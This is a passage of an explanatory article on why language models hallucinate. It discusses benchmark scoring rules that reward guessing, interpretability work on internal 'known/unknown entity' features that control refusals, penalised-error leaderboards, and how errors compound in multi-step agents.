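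Here $\delta$ measures a form of miscalibration, the difference between how often the training text and the model's own text fall among the statements the model would accept. For an unknown birthday, judging a proposed date is no better than a coin toss, so the first term is close to 1. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the second term is only 2/364. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large. So the theorem applies to calibrated models and doesn't make invented answers inevitable in a finished product.

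Fine-tuning could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the second stage of the argument is that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a model has an answer that is 30% likely to be right. The table shows its expected score for guessing under three scoring rules, all of which give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know".

| Points deducted for a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess | Better choice |
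|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | Guess |
| 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | Abstain |
| 3 | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | Abstain |

If a wrong answer loses $L$ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$, which is 50% for a deduction of 1 and 75% for a deduction of 3. Without a deduction, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong, and one could give partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

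OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on the SimpleQA benchmark. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

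Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the deduction in the question itself, so that a model can guess when an exam has no penalty and abstain when the penalty for errors is high. In their 2026 experiment, stating a deduction of 1 raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The consistency check, which had lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, improved the scores of all four models when the deduction was stated. They also report gains with no deduction, but in that case the models chose the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so those gains are not evidence about the same check.

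### Objections to the scoring explanation

The experiment shows that a developer who looked only at accuracy would have a reason to reject the consistency check. It doesn't measure how much accuracy scores influenced the training of any actual model. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so a developer can accept a small loss of accuracy.

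Better incentives also don't help a model that can't estimate its chance of being right. All four models abstained more often when told that they would lose 3 or 9 points for an error, but without the consistency check their average scores were still below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. The title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a paper on stated scoring rules in open language models, points to the same distinction between abstaining and abstaining at the right threshold.

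The first stage of the explanation also has a gap. Book and article titles appear in many places, so few of them should be one-off facts, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute the invented references to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do. The share of one-off facts sets a lower limit on errors but does not explain some of the best-known ones.

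People who consult a chatbot rarely say how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated scoring rule are closer to real use, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1932", which may be what a user needs. Their proposal makes tests fairer to models that abstain when uncertain, but a model in use still has to estimate the stakes itself.

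### Internal signals for known and unknown names

If a model computes some signal that a name is unfamiliar before it answers, fine-tuning could train it to decline to answer when that signal is present. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such signals in Gemma 2, a family of small language models from Google. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

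They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of features. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. Some features were active almost only on one kind of name, across all four subjects. One was active on the unknown names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and another on the known names "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown names came from the middle layers of the network.

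A feature that merely accompanies unfamiliar names might have no effect on the answer. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by changing the activations inside the chat version of the model while it processed 100 questions about unknown names. They added the direction $d$ of a feature to the activations $x$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

The strength $\alpha$ was about twice the usual size of the activations. Adding the "unknown" feature made the smallest model decline almost every question, and also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" feature made refusals slightly rarer. The unchanged model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when the "known" feature was added. Ferrando and colleagues also altered the weights so that no part of the network could write to the "unknown" direction,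 and refusals fell sharply. As a control, they added random features at the same strength.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the pretrained model, before it was fine-tuned to decline questions, so fine-tuning seems to have used an existing signal. They also traced part of the mechanism, finding that the "unknown" feature weakened the components that normally fetch facts about a name. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. The changes were also large enough to push the activations well outside their normal range, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the features can control refusals than of how much they do so in ordinary use.

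Anthropic's researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. In their account, the model declines to answer by default, and features for familiar names switch that default off. The model normally declined to say which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, played. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it claimed that he played chess.

Both studies suggest why a model may invent facts about people who appear in its training data. A model can recognise a name without having learned the fact in question. If the name alone is enough to suppress the refusal, a model asked for the title of a moderately well-known researcher's dissertation will give one, even if it hasn't learned the real title. Ferrando and colleagues also found features that predicted wrong answers more directly, which would be more useful as a warning than a signal that the name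 is familiar.

### Current scores when errors cost points

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The test gives a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining, on a scale from −100 to 100. Soon afterwards, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. According to Artificial Analysis, the top score was 33 in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 44 in September.

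Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, left out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. At the beginning of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered wrongly on 11% of the questions it didn't get right, which implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong.

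| Model | No deduction | 1 point off per error | 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 |

The last column is calculated from the same answers, and a model told about the higher deduction might abstain more often. Still, a student who wants the best guess and a lawyer who must not cite a false case would choose different models from this table.

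The share of errors among the questions a model fails to answer correctly is a poor measure on its own, because a program that always declined to answer would score 0%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest share, at 4%, but its place outside the top three implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In September, a model with only a billion parameters had the lowest share, at 1%.

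### Agents that take many steps

Many language models now work as agents that search, run programs and edit files over dozens of steps. A later search, calculation or payment can rely on a false statement from an early step. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) warns that such errors can grow through later tool calls and transactions.

Suppose an agent's task takes 40 steps, and each step independently has a 2% chance of an error that ruins the result. The agent then succeeds in 45% of tasks. If a check caught two-thirds of these errors and a person corrected them, the success rate would rise to 77%. But if the check also stopped 8% of the correct steps, it would needlessly interrupt the person about three times per task. The detection and false alarm rates are the consistency check's best results on short questions, and they come from different models, so a real agent would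 probably do worse.

Semantic entropy is harder to apply to an agent's steps than to a question about a date. An agent that has to repair a program might sensibly begin by reading the code or by running the tests. Ten samples that split evenly between the two have an entropy of 1 bit, although both are good first steps. The biographies posed the same difficulty, because different versions covered different parts of a life. Sampling every step ten times would also multiply the computation needed for an already long task.

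Some tests of agents now penalise invented facts in the finished work. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis built with the legal software company Harvey, has 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. It compares each finished document with the source documents, and a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. An agent that is unsure of a citation therefore has a reason to leave it out. But the test grades only the final document, so it doesn't measure whether the agent noticed its uncertainty at the step where the error arose, when asking the lawyer could still have prevented it.
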